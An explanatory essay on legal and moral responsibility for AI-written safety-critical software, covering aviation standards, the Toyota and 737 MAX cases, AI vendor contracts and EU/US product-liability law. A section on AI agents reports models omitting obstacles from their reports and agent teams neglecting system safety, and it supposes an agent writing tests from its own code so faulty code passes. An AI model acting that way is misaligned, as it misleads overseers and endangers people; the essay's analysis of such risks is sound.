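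In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Tigard denied that there is even a gap in blame. As *Tragic Choices* summarizes his argument, if people can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If they can't, and a machine is not the kind of thing that people can sensibly blame, then it is a mistake to demand somebody to blame, and there is still no gap.

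The first half of the argument is convincing, and probably covers most cases of bad AI-written code. The second half is less satisfying, because it mainly renames the gap. A bereaved family who learned that nobody was to blame would have lost something, even if they could not say who owed it to them. But Tigard is right that people already accept this in other cases. If a bird broke the sensor on the Ethiopian aircraft, nobody is puzzled that the bird can't be blamed. People asked why one broken sensor could push an airliner's nose down. A company that uses AI to write code should expect some errors, much as an aircraft designer should expect birds, and it is fair to blame the company if a predictable kind of error can kill people.

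Another reply is that Matthias asks for more control than people usually have. *Find the Gap* argues that gaps in knowledge and control are routine when only humans are involved, and that people hold each other responsible anyway because doing so helps make them more responsible. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, could not have supervised every programmer at Collins, and he would have had roughly the same knowledge and control if an AI system had written the code. If it is fair to expect a manager to ask basic questions about a contractor's software, it is also fair to expect this for AI-written software.

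### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite danger is that people will blame somebody too easily. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares human operators of automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had little control over the system, and the system's reputation survives.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The pilots were confused and did not recover, although they had enough altitude to do so. French investigators described a combination of causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

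Elish traced part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when the handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS had a similar weakness. It assumed pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, so a crew that responded more slowly would seem to have caused the accident.

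Operators are sometimes at fault. Elish accepted that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had made the 1979 accident there worse, and KNKT had reasonable criticisms of the Lion Air crew. But operators aren't always blamed. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish thought this was partly because the facts emerged slowly, so investigators had already found the fault by the time the public heard about it.

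Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Her warning still matters for AI-written code, because a company may keep its whole duty to the victims and still make one employee take the blame. Suppose an engineer has to approve 4,000 lines of code from an AI system by the end of the day. The engineer reads some of them, runs the tests and approves the code, and a fault in it later kills someone. The company pays the victim's family and dismisses the engineer for careless checking, but still requires its other engineers to approve 4,000 lines a day.

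The engineer shares some of the blame, because they chose to sign for code they had not read. Under Thompson's standard, "I had no choice" would usually be a weak excuse, although it would be stronger if the engineer would have lost their job for refusing. But the managers deserve more of the blame, because they set a daily quota that left nobody time to read the code.

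## What careful checking of AI-written code requires

If an AI-written dosing program gives a patient a fatal overdose, the family may get no compensation unless the hospital was careless. An aircraft manufacturer is liable for a defective aircraft no matter how careful it was, but it still has to check its software thoroughly enough for the FAA to approve it. The hospital and the manufacturer both need to know how much checking is enough, and whether AI-written code needs more.

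### Reasonable care

A company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonably careful company would have taken in the same situation. No general law lists the steps this requires for software. Lawyers therefore call expert witnesses, who compare what the company did with the industry's written standards, the company's own rules and the dangers it knew about.

Whether a check is required also depends on its cost. In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose, Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula under which a party is careless if it omits a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose one more round of tests on a dosing program would cost a hospital $20,000 and has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a death, which a court would value at $10 million. P × L is $10,000, so the hospital could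 reasonably skip the tests. If they cost only $500, skipping them would be careless. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but they often reason similarly.

An industry's usual practice is strong but not conclusive evidence of what reasonable care requires. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a gale that a radio weather report would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand's court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap and useful precaution.

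### Toyota's source code

In September 2007, Jean Bookout lost control of her 2005 Toyota Camry's throttle while leaving an Oklahoma highway. The brakes did not stop the car. She pulled the parking brake, leaving a 150-foot skid mark, but the car hit an embankment and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. In October 2013 a jury decided that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy that was campaigning for federal rules on vehicle electronics. Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could consider punitive damages.

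The plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota* could argue about the software because their experts had read it. Two years earlier, Toyota had agreed to reveal its source code, the program as its engineers wrote it. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases* (2011) reported that the company said it was confident the evidence would show no defect. Michael Barr, a specialist in software for machines, spent more than 20 months reading the code in a guarded room where nobody could bring paper in or out.

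Barr testified that a memory error could stop one of the tasks, or small programs, running in the engine's computer. That task controlled the throttle and many of the safety checks, so a single failure could leave the throttle open and disable the protection against it. Toyota had a monitor that was supposed to detect stopped tasks, but Barr said it could not detect when a major one had stopped.

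Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified about how Toyota produced the software. The car industry has voluntary coding rules, published by the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA). Toyota used its own rules instead, often broke them, and kept poor records of when and why. The experts also criticized it for having no peer review of the code and for not checking the code in a second processor, which its supplier Denso had provided. Koopman said Toyota had taken some care but "did not reach the level of accepted practice" for software that lives depend on.

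The lack of peer review and the unchecked supplier code are better evidence of carelessness than the 81,514 violations of the MISRA rules that Barr counted, because a jury can understand them without counting anything and Toyota could have corrected both. An industry rule of thumb associates every 30 violations with one major bug and three minor ones. That would imply about 2,700 major bugs in the engine software, which is hard to believe of a popular car that usually worked.

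The link between the software and the crash was less certain. A dead task would leave no trace, so Barr could say only that one had more likely than not caused the crash. NASA engineers had studied the software for the government in 2010 without finding a fault that explained such accidents. Barr replied that the engineers had been short of time, had not seen all the code, and had received false information from Toyota about the car's protection against memory errors. The plaintiffs' lawyer thought the skid marks had also helped persuade the jury, because they showed that Bookout was braking.

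A Los Angeles jury had found for Toyota in another acceleration case two weeks earlier, after a ten-week trial, according to the law firm Bowman and Brooke's *Landmark Trial for Toyota Concludes* (2013). The two verdicts don't conflict, because the Oklahoma jury was the first to hear any opinions about defects in Toyota's software, according to Barr's account in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013).

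Judging by the case, experts examining AI-written code would want to know which coding rules the company chose, whether it followed them, who reviewed the code, and whether anyone checked the parts that came from elsewhere. They might also have more to read, because a company that uses AI agents can keep the instructions it gave them, their logs, and records of how long engineers took to approve each change after opening it. Such records would help protect a careful company, but they would be very damaging if they showed engineers approving changes in 90 seconds.

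### How aviation checks code

Koopman had to argue from voluntary standards, but aviation has a more definite answer in DO-178C, a 2011 document by RTCA, an American standards organization, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to show that an aircraft's software meets their rules. EASA's guidance *AMC 20-115D* (2017) calls it an acceptable means "but not the only means", and a manufacturer may propose another method if it gives an equal level of safety.

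DO-178C sorts software into levels according to the worst that could happen if it misbehaved. A higher level brings more objectives, and the developer must achieve more of them "with independence", meaning that the person who checks the work is not the person who did it:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition in every decision |
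| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No minimum |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No minimum |

Developers turn system requirements into software requirements, then into a detailed design, and then into code. They record the links between these stages so that someone can trace a requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, or trace a line of code back to the requirement that explains why it is there. Code without a requirement is a warning sign, because nobody asked for what it does.

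Coverage measures how much of the code the tests run. Suppose a program opens a valve if the pressure is high and the pump is off. At Level C, one test in which the valve opens is enough, because it runs the statement that opens the valve. Level B also needs a test in which the valve stays shut. At Level A, the tests must show that the pressure and the pump can each change the result on their own. This takes three tests, one with high pressure and the pump off, one with high pressure and the pump on, and one without high pressure and the pump off.

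Even these strict checks can't show that the requirements are safe. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C and found that it depends on a separate safety process and sound system requirements, both of which it assumes. Boeing gave MCAS a Major rating, which calls for at least Level C. Level A would have added nine objectives and much more independent checking, but the MCAS code would probably still have passed, because it did what Boeing had specified.

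AI-written code can go through the same reviews and tests as code written by a person. Independent checking is harder to arrange, because its purpose is to prevent one misunderstanding from affecting both the code and the check. A second copy of the same AI model may well misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way as the first. A company that wants an independent check should use a person, or at least a different kind of tool.

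Holloway and Graydon also found that the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all of the objectives were necessary, but often disagreed about why. This makes it hard to say which checks a company could safely change for AI-written code, because the company would need to know what a check is for to tell whether a replacement does the same job.

### When a tool needs to prove itself

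Engineers have long used tools that write or check code. Aviation regulators care less about how such a tool works than about whether a company checks its output or relies on it unchecked. If a company uses a tool to skip, reduce or automate a check that DO-178C requires, and nobody verifies the tool's output, the company must qualify the tool by producing evidence that it can be trusted for that use. DO-330, a companion document, explains how.

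Suppose a company is writing Level A software to control an aircraft's cabin pressure, and an AI system produces 5,000 lines of it. The company's engineers compare every line with the requirements, write tests from those requirements and measure how much of the code the tests cover. Other people check their work where Level A requires it. The AI system needs no qualification, because its code goes through the same checks as a human programmer's. Using it saves the company time on writing the code but not on checking it.

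A second company uses the same AI system but skips the line-by-line review, since the system's code has been good so far. It is now relying on a tool that could put an error into the aircraft. The tool therefore has to meet the strictest of five tool qualification levels, TQL-1. The required level depends on the software and on the tool's job:

| Software level | Tool writes code that nobody fully checks | Tool checks code, and its result also replaces other work | Tool only checks code |
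|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Conventional code generators can reach TQL-1 because they translate a diagram into code by fixed rules that engineers can write down and test one by one. A language model has no such list of rules. EASA also expects a company to analyze the effects of any change to a qualified tool or the environment it runs in, and AI companies now release new models every few months. For now, checking the AI's code makes much more sense for a manufacturer than trying to qualify the AI.

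If a second AI system reviews the code in place of a person, the company also has to qualify that system as a checking tool, because it could miss an error. The required level is lower than for a tool that writes code, because a bad checker can't insert a fault by itself. But the company would still have to state what the reviewer can reliably find, which is much harder when it looks for any mistake than when it looks only for division by zero.

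### What the regulators had said by late 2026

Most of the new aviation rules on AI concern systems that use AI in operation, such as a camera that recognizes a runway. EASA proposed its first detailed rules in November 2025. They cover systems that learn from data, and EASA plans to later add generative AI, the kind that writes code, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The guidance that EASA (2026) opened for comment in June also covers operations with no human user present. Neither text would obviously cover fixed-rule software such as MCAS just because an AI system had written it, and the same is true of California's ban on blaming the AI.

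EASA treats AI-based tools as a separate strand of work (Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). Its clearest statement about them is in a discussion paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. EASA (2026) wrote that AI tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If a company relies on a tool's output in safety-related work without such checks, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This principle is sensible and nearly the same as the one in DO-330, but the discussion paper isn't binding.

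The consultancy JDA Solutions' *BWB and AI* (2026) found no FAA rule or advisory circular on AI-based aircraft design and predicted that the agency would hold AI's output to the existing safety requirements. AI-written code would presumably have to meet them too. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2024) applied only to the agency's own employees and contractors, and it was due to expire in October 2025.

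Two relevant standards were still in draft in June 2026, according to ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. The international standard, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is mainly about products that contain AI, and its drafters planned to publish it by the end of the year.

A manufacturer that uses AI to write flight software has to work from rules that regulators wrote for other tools. This does not leave a serious gap if the company checks everything. It is less clear how the rules apply to a company that wants to check less, and regulators should not allow that just because the AI has performed well on other projects.

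### How AI agents behave as authors and reviewers

Companies increasingly give programming work to teams of AI agents that divide the task and review one another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders running the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

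The researchers had made these goals incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 95 percent of the sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to either miss too many cases or overspend.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did, so they missed about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two slightly older models and 5 points or less for the other two.

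The teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was failing to identify sick patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. In the researchers' statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Each agent tended to stay within its own part of the job.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each coder a reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system was little more successful. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

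The study measured how agents traded safety against cost, not how many bugs they wrote, and it tested only Claude models on small programs. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's team did almost as well as a single agent. The 59-point figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of what would happen with flight software. The finding about reviewers is still worrying, because careful checks of every part can miss a fault in how the parts work together.

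An agent may also leave out something its supervisor needs to know. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out obstacles they had met, such as a missing file that blocked their work. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions, and the new models did about as well as the old one on most of the company's other alignment tests.

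A missing explanation can matter more to a reviewer than a bad line of code. An engineer who reads "all tests pass" will look for different problems than one who reads "I could not run the tests for aircraft without the optional display". A company should therefore require its agents to list what they could not do and what they assumed, and check some of these lists against the logs.

### The July 2015 fix, with an AI agent as its author

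The fix that disabled the AOA Disagree alert on most 737 MAX aircraft is a good test of these checks, because the change was small and looked correct. Suppose Collins gives an AI agent Boeing's problem report about alerts based on invalid sensor readings, and the agent makes the same change Collins's engineers made, so the alert appears only if the optional indicator is on the display.

A retest of the reported problem would pass, as it did for Boeing, but tracing the code to its requirements should reveal the defect. A reviewer who asks which requirement makes the alert depend on the indicator will find either that none does or that Boeing rejected the idea eight months earlier. DO-178C also requires software developers to pass any requirements they add themselves to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system. In this case that was Boeing, which could then have pointed out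 the conflict.

Whether coverage would expose the fault depends on the software level. At Levels B and C, testers could meet the coverage requirement using only a display with the indicator, since the alert could appear in one test and stay off in another. At Level A, the tests must show that the indicator can change the result on its own, so someone has to try disagreeing readings on a display without it. The alert would not appear, and a tester who had taken the expected result from Boeing's instruction would see the mistake.

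But if the AI agent wrote both the code and the tests, it might take the expected result from its own code and record the missing alert as correct. The test would pass and the coverage figure would be perfect. This is a good reason to have someone other than the code's author decide the expected result of each test, whether the author is an AI or a person.

A change impact analysis might also have caught the fault. Under EASA's guidance, published two years after the fix, developers should consider everything a change affects, not only the items they modified. When a change makes a required function depend on an optional feature, someone should ask what happens on aircraft without that feature.

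DO-178C already called for this kind of analysis in 2015, and people still let the fault through. An AI author would not have weakened the formal checks and could have made them easier, since a tool could have tested the alert in all four combinations of indicator and data validity within seconds.

Collins's engineers had also asked Boeing in June 2014 whether the alert should depend on the indicator. Whether an AI agent would have asked the same question depends mostly on its instructions. The engineers found the gap while checking requirements, and a current AI system given that task would have a good chance of finding it too. An agent told only to write the code would be more likely to pick one interpretation, and its supervisor might never learn that there had been a choice.

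The agent would also have needed to know the answer Boeing gave in July 2015. If Collins had given it access, it could have searched the records of every joint review much faster than a person. But an agent that worked on the display for months might have lost the answer. When an agent's working memory fills up, many systems replace the earlier work with a summary, which can leave out how a component behaves or why a fix failed, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's remedy is to let the agent keep notes, but writing Boeing's answer into the requirement would be safer, because every later author and tester would see it.

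### Cheaper checks and larger volumes

Some of the most useful checks are becoming quick and easy to run. Software can compare code with the MISRA rules automatically, and the *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) is about applying those rules to code from several AI models. Under Hand's formula, skipping a precaution that was once too expensive can become negligent when its cost falls. The owner of the *T.J. Hooper* could not excuse the tug's lack of a radio by pointing out that other tugs had none. Companies will likewise find it increasingly hard to excuse the lack of a test that an AI system could have written in a minute.

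Some of these checks can be stronger than tests. A model checker is a program that searches for any input, within set limits, that would break a stated rule. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave language models requirements in ordinary English and the code meant to satisfy them, including a program that monitors redundant signals in aircraft. The models translated each requirement into a precise rule, and a model checker compared the code with it. The researchers ran the checking on an ordinary laptop and used two online models for the translation. A much smaller model failed every task.

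This division of labor is promising because an unreliable AI doesn't make the model checker unreliable. But the AI can still translate a requirement into the wrong rule, and then the checker will prove the wrong thing. A person should read each rule, which is usually much shorter than the code. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) proposes using similar mathematical checks on safety-critical AI-generated software.

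Cheap checks of the code would have done little about MCAS, because they can't show that a pilot will take longer than three seconds to respond. The standard of care should therefore rise most for implementation faults. To catch specification faults, a company would still need people who understand aircraft and pilots, and any money saved on testing might be well spent on them.

The opposite worry is that AI writes so much code that an engineer's signature stops meaning anything. The engineer in the earlier example had to approve 4,000 lines in one day. At 200 lines an hour, reading them with care would take 20 hours, so the signature would not show that all the code had been carefully checked. EASA similarly warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough when AI is in operation.

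AI reviewers can help, but they don't remove the bottleneck. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) summarizes earlier research, which found that automated reviewers can save people effort but can also produce more comments without making reviews faster. An analysis of more than 22,000 AI review comments found that programmers were more likely to act on those that included a concrete code suggestion. Such comments are useful, but because the suggestions are easy to accept, programmers may accept them without thinking.

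The volume of AI-written code is a serious worry for ordinary software, which a company can usually release as soon as someone approves it. It is less serious for airliners, because DO-178C requires evidence of reviews and tests regardless of what an engineer signs. If AI doubles the amount of flight code, the reviews and tests double too, unless the company qualifies a tool to do some of them. A manufacturer might then press the FAA to accept less checking, and the agency would be right to refuse.

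One engineer can't vouch for 4,000 lines of code in a day, but their signature can still be meaningful if it covers what they can check. They may be able to confirm that the requirements are clear, that someone other than the code's author wrote the expected test results, and that the tests covered every version of the product. They should also read the most dangerous parts of the code in full. If these checks would take too long, the company should release less code.

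## Whether the AI vendor shares the loss

A company can check AI-written code carefully and still release a fault that kills someone. If it sold the product, it will have to compensate the victims, and it may then ask the AI vendor, which supplied the model or coding agent, to pay part of the compensation. Under the vendors' standard contracts, it would recover almost nothing. The vendor could lose much more if the victims sued it directly, because they never agreed to its contract, but it is not yet clear when such a claim would succeed.

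### What the vendors promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* give the customer ownership of the AI's output and make the customer responsible for deciding whether that output is suitable and whether a person should review it. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and doesn't promise that the output is accurate or error-free. It won't pay consequential damages, meaning indirect losses from a breach, such as lost profits. For other losses, its liability is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even if the claim is for negligence or strict product liability.

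Anthropic also offers an indemnity that isn't subject to the 12-month limit, but it covers only claims that the customer's use of the service or its output violates an intellectual property right, such as a copyright. If a programmer sues an aircraft manufacturer because Anthropic's model reproduced their code, Anthropic may have to pay the damages. The indemnity doesn't cover lawsuits over deaths caused by faulty code. Even for copyright claims, it has gaps for flight software, because it excludes claims that arise from changing the output or combining it with other companies' technology.

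OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 is similar. OpenAI guarantees that its service will work substantially as its documentation describes, but the customer is "solely responsible" for how it uses the output and for checking that it is accurate. The agreement again limits liability to 12 months' fees, but with an exception for gross negligence and willful misconduct that Anthropic's terms do not list. The version dated January 2026 keeps that exception, according to *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

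OpenAI's agreement could even require the integrator to pay OpenAI. The customer must indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims related to "Customer Content", which includes the output, and the 12-month limit doesn't apply to indemnities. If a family sued OpenAI over faulty code and won, OpenAI could try to recover the whole sum from the integrator. It might not succeed, because courts in many states won't make one company pay for another's negligence unless the contract clearly requires it. Anthropic's equivalent clause is narrower and covers claims about what the customer put into the system or about uses that break Anthropic's rules.

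GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sells the coding assistant Copilot. Under terms that GitHub replaced for new subscriptions in March 2026, customers kept "all responsibility" for their code, including any suggestions they accepted from Copilot (ConductAtlas, 2026). GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) announced that GitHub had extended its indemnity to preview versions of its software and removed the usual liability cap from it, but this indemnity also concerns intellectual property. Google Cloud similarly describes its indemnity for AI output as covering intellectual property claims by third parties.

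The vendors had good commercial reasons to cover copyright claims but not injuries. Customers were worried about copyright lawsuits, and the vendors chose the training data that could lead to them. Injuries depend much more on what the customer builds.

### Limits on dangerous uses

The vendors' rules on safety-critical work could also affect who pays. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, including "product safety components". This rule allows an aircraft manufacturer to use AI to write flight software that its engineers check, but probably bars it from letting an agent approve and release that software by itself.

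A manufacturer that did this would have taken a foolish risk and broken its contract. Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer that breaks OpenAI's policies loses its protection against claims for consequential damages and must indemnify OpenAI against claims that result from the breach.

Google prohibits "high-risk activities", such as air traffic control, where the use or failure of its service could reasonably be expected to cause death or injury. In October 2026 it extended the ban to customers' AI agents, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*. Writing flight software that people then test for months is less clearly a high-risk activity, since an aircraft in the air doesn't depend on the service that wrote its code. A manufacturer should still get written permission first, so that it knows Google's view before any crash.

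### The $30 million award again

An aerospace supplier normally promises more than an AI vendor does. Contracts vary, and companies often keep the important terms confidential, but an integrator usually wants the supplier to guarantee that the part meets the specification, to pay for injury claims that its faulty work causes, and to carry enough insurance to cover those claims.

In the earlier example, a family won $30 million, and the jury found the integrator 80 percent at fault and its supplier 20 percent. Suppose the integrator had instead used an AI system, and the jury found the AI vendor 20 percent at fault. The integrator had paid the vendor $120,000 in the previous year, which is another invented figure:

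| Who wrote the code, and on what terms | Integrator recovers | Integrator's final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, contribution according to fault | $6 million | $24 million |
| Supplier, indemnity with a $10 million limit | $10 million | $20 million |
| AI vendor, liability limited to a year's fees | At most $120,000 | At least $29.88 million |

The integrator is $5.88 million worse off than if it could claim contribution from a supplier. It recovers 0.4 percent of the award from a vendor the jury held 20 percent responsible. It might recover nothing, because the vendor could argue that the integrator's payments to victims are consequential losses, which the contract excludes entirely.

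Anthropic's limit on liability covers any damages "arising out of or related to" its terms, including claims in tort, such as negligence, so it would probably cover a claim for contribution. OpenAI limits its liability "under the Agreement", which leaves an integrator more room to argue that a right to contribution comes from state law and not from the contract.

The limits on vendors' liability are easier to defend than they look from these figures. An AI vendor sells the same service to companies writing flight software and companies writing crossword apps, and it often doesn't know what the code will do. Collins knew that MCAS would move an airliner's tail, so it could account for that in its price. The integrator also decides how thoroughly to check the code. If vendors had to share the cost of every customer's accidents, they would charge everyone more or refuse safety-critical work.

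The best argument against the limits is that only the vendor can correct a fault in the model itself. If a model makes the same mistake for hundreds of customers, each can fix only its own code. A bill for $120,000 gives the vendor little reason to hurry. The vendor might worry more about losing customers, but they will leave only if they can trace their problems to the model.

A large manufacturer can try to negotiate better terms with the AI vendor, or it can keep buying software from a supplier whose engineers use AI. If Collins used an AI system to write flight software, its promises to Boeing would not change, and Collins would bear any part of the loss that it couldn't recover from the AI vendor. Boeing would pay for this in the price of the software, but Collins would also have a financial reason to check the code.

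### The new European rules

A contract between an AI vendor and an integrator doesn't bind the passengers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will make it easier for them to sue software makers. It replaces a 1985 directive on defective products and covers products first sold or put into use from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 added products first sold on that day, which the original text had left under neither the old rules nor the new ones.

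The relevant date is that of the individual product, not its design. The rules will therefore cover a 737 that Boeing first delivers to a European airline in 2027, although its design is much older. They do not cover either of the aircraft that crashed, but the 737 MAX is a useful illustration of how they would work:

| Article | Rule | Applied to the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| 4(1) | Software is a product | MCAS would count, even apart from the aircraft |
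| 8(1) | The makers of the finished product and of a defective component are both liable | Victims could sue Boeing and Collins |
| 11(1)(f) | A component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions | Collins would have a strong defense for MCAS but a weak one for the AOA Disagree alert |
| 12(1) | Companies liable for the same damage can each have to pay all of it | Victims could collect everything from either company |
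| 15 | No contract can limit or exclude liability to the injured person | Neither company could rely on a cap |

A component maker can also use the general defenses. Under Article 11(1)(e), for instance, it avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A company couldn't use this defense just because its AI system had surprised it, since the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect. Ordinary tests could have found the fault in the AOA Disagree alert. Article 18 lets countries keep older laws that deny companies this defense, or remove it for particular kinds of product.

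Victims still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has made a plausible case, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect that is likely but too technically complex to prove. If an AI agent wrote the code, the evidence could include its instructions and logs, so a manufacturer that had deleted them might have to rebut a presumption of defect.

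Once a company has paid the victims, Article 14 lets it pursue the other liable companies under national law. Article 12(2) makes an exception for small software firms whose customers have agreed by contract not to claim against them. For example, if a 12-person company writes a defective program for a fuel gauge and the aircraft manufacturer has made that promise, the manufacturer can't claim against the company. The exception covers firms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, counting any companies linked to them. It protects the firm only from its customer, so victims can still sue the firm.

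OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are far too large to qualify for this exception, but they may not need it. Article 15 protects only the injured person, so a limit on what an AI vendor owes another company could still be valid. Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with European customers, and an arbitrator in Dublin would decide a dispute about the limit. The integrator's loss in the $30 million example could therefore be much the same in Europe, unless the victims collected some of the money directly from the vendor.

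A directive generally binds private companies only once a country has put it into national law. Article 22 requires countries to do this by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved its bill a year earlier, but countries often miss such deadlines. In a country that is late, victims would have to sue a company under the old national law, which courts would interpret as far as possible to fit the new rules. Victims could also try to claim compensation from the government for the delay.

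### Is a code generator part of the aircraft?

An AI model that runs on an aircraft, for example to recognize a runway in a camera image, is clearly a component. An AI system that wrote the flight software stays on the vendor's computers, and the aircraft would fly just as well if the vendor switched it off. That system is more like a tool for making a component, such as a lathe that shaped one of the aircraft's bolts.

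The generated code, like the bolt, ends up in the aircraft. Article 4(4) allows a component to be intangible, so the finished software is one. Its manufacturer is harder to identify. Article 4(10) defines a manufacturer as anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces" a product, and a victim could argue that the AI vendor produced the code just as Collins produced the code for MCAS.

The vendor could reply that its customer wrote the instructions, chose which code to keep, tested it and owned it. The vendor could also cite the directive's preamble, which excludes the mere source code of software from the definition of a product. Source code can't do anything until someone turns it into a working program. If the vendor supplied only the source code and the integrator did the rest, the vendor may not have supplied a product.

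The vendor's position seems stronger when engineers direct the work and check the result. It is weaker when an agent turns a one-line request into a complete, working program, because the customer has developed very little. Even then, Article 11(1)(f) would protect the vendor if the customer's instructions caused the defect. An AI vendor whose system had coded MCAS as instructed would have the same defense as Collins.

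A victim could avoid the question by arguing that the code generator is itself a defective product. As software, it falls under Article 4(1) whether or not it is part of an aircraft. Similarly, if a faulty gauge made a lathe cut every bolt too thin and a wing came off, the lathe's maker would be unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the lathe was not part of the aircraft.

The hard part is showing that the generator is defective. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given how the maker presents it, and AI vendors warn customers to check the output. One wrong line of code is therefore weak evidence of a defect. The claim would be much stronger if a model regularly left out a safety check in long tasks and the vendor knew this but did not warn its customers. The integrator's failure to catch the error would not reduce what the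 vendor owed the victim, because Article 13(1) does not let a third party's mistake reduce a company's liability.

### AI as a product in the United States

American law is less settled. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but treats other things as products when people sell and use them in a similar way. Courts have had little trouble with software built into a car or an aircraft, because the victim can sue over the whole vehicle. They have disagreed about whether software sold separately is a product.

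*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) concerned two people who became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might be a product too.

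AI-written code seems closer to the chart than to the book, because engineers want flight software to work and don't read it for its ideas. A vendor could still compare its system to a consultant giving advice, since the customer decides whether to use the code.

Courts have begun to consider this question for chatbots. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbots a 14-year-old boy had used heavily before he killed himself. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned ideas the chatbot had expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling dealt with harm to the app's own user, whereas an airline passenger would be suing over a coding tool that somebody else had used years earlier.

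Two federal bills from 2025 would shift the loss in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them under federal law. It would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which could affect the 12-month limits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June, would protect AI developers from many claims when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their tools, if the developers publish certain information about how their systems work.

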